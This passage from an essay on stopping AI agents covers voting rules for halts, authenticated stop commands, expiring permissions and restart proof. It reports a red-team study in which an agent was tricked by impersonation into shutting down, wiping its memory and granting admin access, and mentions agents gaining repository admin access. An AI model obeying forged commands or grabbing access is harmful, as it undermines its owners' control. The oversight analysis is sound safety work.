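| It always calls for a halt | 2.7% | 14% |
| It never calls for a halt | 22% | 0.7% |

### The unilateralist's curse

Even honest, unbiased people can halt agents too often if each may act alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) models a group in which any member can take an action that affects everybody. Each member estimates the action's value to the common good, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive, so one positive estimate is enough for the action to happen.

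Suppose the action is harmful, with a value of −1 on a scale where the errors in people's estimates have a standard deviation of 1. One person has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking it worthwhile. With four people, the chance that at least one acts is about 50%. The same formula gives the chance of a false halt when one call is enough.

The problem also arises in reverse, when any one party can block something that needs everyone's help. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a Norse myth in which the goddess of the underworld promises to release the dead god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. One giantess refuses, so he stays in the underworld. A halt that needs unanimous support can likewise fail because one party refuses.

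Their remedy is a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone. They can do this by sharing their evidence, allowing for the chance that they are the outlier, or following a rule about who decides. A vote uses everyone's judgement. As a group grows, the average of its members' independent estimates tends to get closer to the truth, while the highest estimate tends to get further from it.

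One advantage of having each person allow for the chance that they are the outlier is that nobody has to communicate. In one of the paper's examples, if only one person can act, they should proceed when they estimate the value to be above 0. The threshold rises to 0.54 if two people can each act, and to 1 if four can.

The marketplace's four parties could keep the one-call rule but each require stronger evidence before calling a halt. If the evidence follows a normal distribution, a party that cuts its false alarms from 5% to 1% will miss 56% of emergencies instead of 30%. Together, the four would miss 10% of emergencies and make false halts on 3.9% of normal days. These rates are somewhat worse than the two-call rule's, but the one-call rule would work when the parties cannot reach one another.

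The blog post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that a general rule of conformity would slow progress. It quotes the published version of the argument, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), which concedes that people who acted alone may have done more good than harm over history, because so many other pressures discourage acting alone.

Similar pressures discourage halts. A deployer loses income when its agent stops, and OpenAI's on-call staff saw no need to end the test run in June. Making small halts easy may therefore correct a bias towards letting agents run. The case for making large halts easy is weaker, because one person's error can disrupt thousands of users.

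### Forged stop commands

When more parties can stop an agent, an impostor has more parties to impersonate. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), by Natalie Shapira and colleagues, describes the agent that shut down for a stranger and explains why it obeyed.

On the chat service Discord, a researcher playing the attacker asked the agent, Ash, for other people's private information. Ash refused and referred the request to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash noticed that the account's permanent ID had not changed and refused again.

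The trick worked in a new private channel, where Ash had no access to the earlier conversation or its earlier suspicions. Ash judged the sender by name and tone. It accepted an order to shut down, deleted the files that held its memory and settings, and gave the attacker administrative access.

An agent can also pass a forged command on to others. In another test, a researcher persuaded Ash to follow a "constitution" stored in an online document that the researcher could edit. The researcher later added a "holiday" on which Ash was supposed to make other agents shut down, and Ash tried to.

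Storing the owner's permanent ID in Ash's instructions would have helped on Discord, but agents also work in places that have no such ID. A reliable stop command needs several protections:

- The sender signs the command with a secret digital key, and the recipient checks the signature.
- The recipient checks that this sender may order this measure against this agent. The freight firm may stop its own agent but not the distributor's.
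- The command carries a time and a number that works only once, so nobody can record a genuine command and send it again next week.
- The checks run on software that the agent cannot change.

Perez also would not let the agent judge whether it must obey a command. OpenAI's agents had gained administrator access to a shared repository by early July, so the keys for stopping agents belong on a system that agents cannot reach. The opinion piece in the Washington Examiner dismisses as science fiction scenarios like the one it opens with, in which an AI changes its servers' passwords to lock out its controllers.

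An agent's promise to stop is no substitute for a way to halt it. In another test, a researcher used a real breach of privacy to press Ash into one concession after another, until it agreed to leave the server. Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it had no way to mute itself and answered whenever someone new wrote to it. When its owner then told it to stay, it agreed at once.

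Strict checks can also block a genuine halt, for example if the only person with the key is on a plane. The marketplace could require stricter checks for more disruptive measures. It might accept a phone call from a known number for a two-hour hold on one agent's large orders, but require two signed commands to pause all glove trading, so that a thief with one stolen key could cause only minor disruption.

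### Permissions that lapse unless someone renews them

Nobody has to send a stop command if an agent's permission expires automatically. Process plants often use this principle, with equipment that moves to its safe state if the power or the control signal fails. The marketplace could give each agent a permission that lasts an hour and renew it only while orders look normal.

Some researchers would build the same principle into the processors that run large models. Perez cites a 2024 proposal by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for a security module that would keep a chip working only if someone periodically renewed its licence key. In 2025 James Petrie and Aarne described built-in software that would need occasional authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator. Under either design, a company's own judgement that a system was safe would not be enough to keep it running.

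The power to stop the chips would pass to whoever signs the renewals. A manufacturer could use it to demand higher fees, and a government could use it against data centres in another country. The Pentagon would have more reason to fear a remote switch if chips needed their maker's regular approval. An outage at the office that signs the renewals could also stop the chips used by hospitals and banks that had done nothing wrong.

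Several parties could share the renewals, but there is still a choice between letting one refusal halt the system and requiring several. Suppose each of four signers fails to renew on time in 1% of cases, through illness or a broken server. If a chip needs all four signatures, it will stop by accident in 3.9% of renewal periods. If it needs only three, accidents fall to 0.06%, but stopping a dangerous system takes two refusals.

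If a permission lasts a week, an agent that becomes dangerous at a random moment will keep it for another three and a half days on average. Shorter periods reduce that delay but require more renewals, and a regulator with thousands to sign may start approving them automatically. Perez notes that the scheme is no more reliable than the evidence behind each renewal.

### Keeping a halted agent safe

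A halt can fail later if nobody looks after the stopped system. On July 5, 2013, an engineer parked a train loaded with crude oil on a slope above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic. He set too few hand brakes to hold it, so it also depended on its air brakes. That night a fire broke out in the locomotive, and firefighters switched the engine off, as the railway's instructions directed. With the engine off, the air brakes slowly lost pressure. The train rolled into the town, where fire and explosions killed 47 people.

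Perez uses the disaster to show that rules must cover the state a system is left in. Several parties acting separately on an agent could make a similar mistake. If the marketplace suspends the buying agent while staff are relying on it to cancel an order for 300 cases, the order goes ahead. Whoever orders a halt should name one person to take charge of the agent's unfinished orders and credentials.

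That person also needs the agent's records. The forged command to Ash wiped the files that showed whom it had dealt with and what it had agreed to. A right to pause an agent should therefore never include a right to delete it, and copies of its records should be stored where the agent cannot alter them.

### How long a halt should last

A halt that one party can start should end automatically unless another party confirms it. On the marketplace, any of the four parties could hold an agent's large orders for two hours, and a second party would have to agree to extend the hold. If all four had to approve a restart instead, one rival could make the hold permanent by withholding approval.

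H.R. 9917, the American kill-switch bill, has the opposite default and keeps the system off if officials do not respond. A shutdown order has no end date, and if the Secretary of Homeland Security does not answer a company's request for reconsideration within five days, the request counts as refused. The Clean Air Act puts tighter limits on the government. If going to court is impractical, the environmental regulator can issue its own emergency order, but only for up to sixty days.

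An official can get around a halt's end date by ordering another halt. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US Interior Department ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A judge blocked this "blanket moratorium, with no parameters" because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department withdrew the order and issued a similar one. The judge held the department in contempt, but an appeals court disagreed because the judge's ruling covered only the first order. Perez notes that rigs left the Gulf of Mexico and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. A time limit on agent halts should therefore apply to the combined length of all halts ordered for the same reason.

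### Proof before a restart

Aviation has a more developed procedure for ending a halt. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, China grounded the model on March 11, 2019, and European regulators followed a day later. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded it on March 13, the last of the main authorities to do so. They all acted before anyone had established the cause. The FAA's order took effect immediately but let aircraft already in the air finish their flights, so the halt itself did not put them in danger.

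The order set no date for the aircraft's return. Boeing had to change the software that contributed to the crashes, and regulators reviewed the changes and the pilots' training. The FAA lifted the ban in November 2020, after twenty months, but each aircraft still had to receive the required corrections before it could fly. Perez emphasises that the fleet could return once there was proof that the risk was gone, whether or not the accident investigations had finished.

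Halts that expire automatically are compatible with requiring proof before a restart, because the two rules suit different stages. A short halt rests on suspicion, so the party that wants to extend it should produce more evidence. Once investigators have found a dangerous fault, the company that wants to restart its agents should prove that it has fixed the fault.

OpenAI had much less proof when it restarted its evaluations on July 7, and by the next day its agents had a new message board.

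For the glove agents, proof would have to cover all three together, because each behaved acceptably alone. The companies could replay the road closure in a copy of the marketplace and check whether the orders spiral again. If the loop appears at random, they will need many runs. About 300 runs without a loop would show, with 95% confidence, that it occurs in fewer than one run in a hundred. The marketplace could then readmit the agents with a low order limit for a few days, since real customers may do things the test did not include.

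The companies can run these tests, but they should not be the only ones to certify the results, because each loses money while its agent is off. Similarly, the FAA rather than Boeing decided when the 737 MAX could fly again. The independent monitor and one other party could approve the restart.

### Who pays for a wrongful halt

H.R. 9917 provides no compensation for a company that the government stops by mistake, or for its customers. The marketplace's membership terms could specify in advance who would be compensated for a mistaken halt.

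Making the party that calls a halt pay for every mistake would discourage useful halts. Suppose a mistaken halt costs $6,000 and a halt in a real emergency saves a net $48,000. Halting is worthwhile if the chance of a real emergency is above 11%. But if the party calling the halt must pay the full $6,000 for a mistake and would receive only a tenth of the saving, it will wait until the chance is above 56%. If it pays nothing for mistakes, it has no financial reason to check its evidence.

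The monitor receives a tenth of the saving from a pause, so making it pay a tenth of the cost of a wrongful pause returns its threshold to 11%. A fund financed by small fees on all trades could cover the rest, since every member benefits from the protection. Anyone who forged a command or knowingly halted a harmless rival should pay in full. Parties that followed the published procedure in good faith would need protection from further lawsuits, similar to the immunity proposed for grid operators.

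The fund would also need fixed rates, such as $100 for each mistaken two-hour hold. Otherwise a distributor could claim that the hold lost it an unusually large sale. The marketplace could reduce the losses by reversing orders that went wrong during the halt, as exchanges cancel some trades.

### Perez's proposal and its weak points

Perez would make many of these safeguards law. Every firm in a position to stop an agent would have to maintain the means to do so and use it when an authority orders. A shared plan would have to bind all the firms needed for a halt before the agents are deployed. The law would also require hospitals, banks and utilities to be able to provide a minimum service while their AI is off, and would delay some irreversible actions so that a person has time to intervene.

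In an emergency, the agency that oversees the system could order cloud hosts, model-hosting services and the gateways between agents and their tools to interrupt a specified activity. It could do this only to avert serious, imminent harm. Each order would have to:

- state its reasons and limit disruption to other users;
- expire after a short period unless the agency shows again that it is necessary;
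- set the conditions for a restart and name who may certify that the company has met them;
- be open to prompt review.

This would fill gaps in current law, under which the cloud host of an abandoned agent has no AI-specific duty to be able to stop it, and nobody has to plan a joint halt. The shared plan would work well on the glove marketplace, where the members know one another. It would be much harder to apply on public websites, because an hour after its deployer signs the plan, an agent may find a new freight board whose owner has never heard of the plan.

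Stop controls at several points would also give attackers several targets. Even if every firm authenticates commands, a small marketplace may not be able to protect its keys as well as a large cloud host. The law could require less of small firms, or let them pay a specialist to run the controls.

The emergency power relies on one agency to make the right decision, with review afterwards. That may be enough for a halt that affects a single server, but an order that stops a model-hosting service with thousands of customers could do great damage in the first hour, before any court reviews it. Requiring a second signature, for instance from a judge on call, would reduce that risk. If the judge could not be reached, the agency could act alone for a few hours, using the narrowest measure that would contain the harm.
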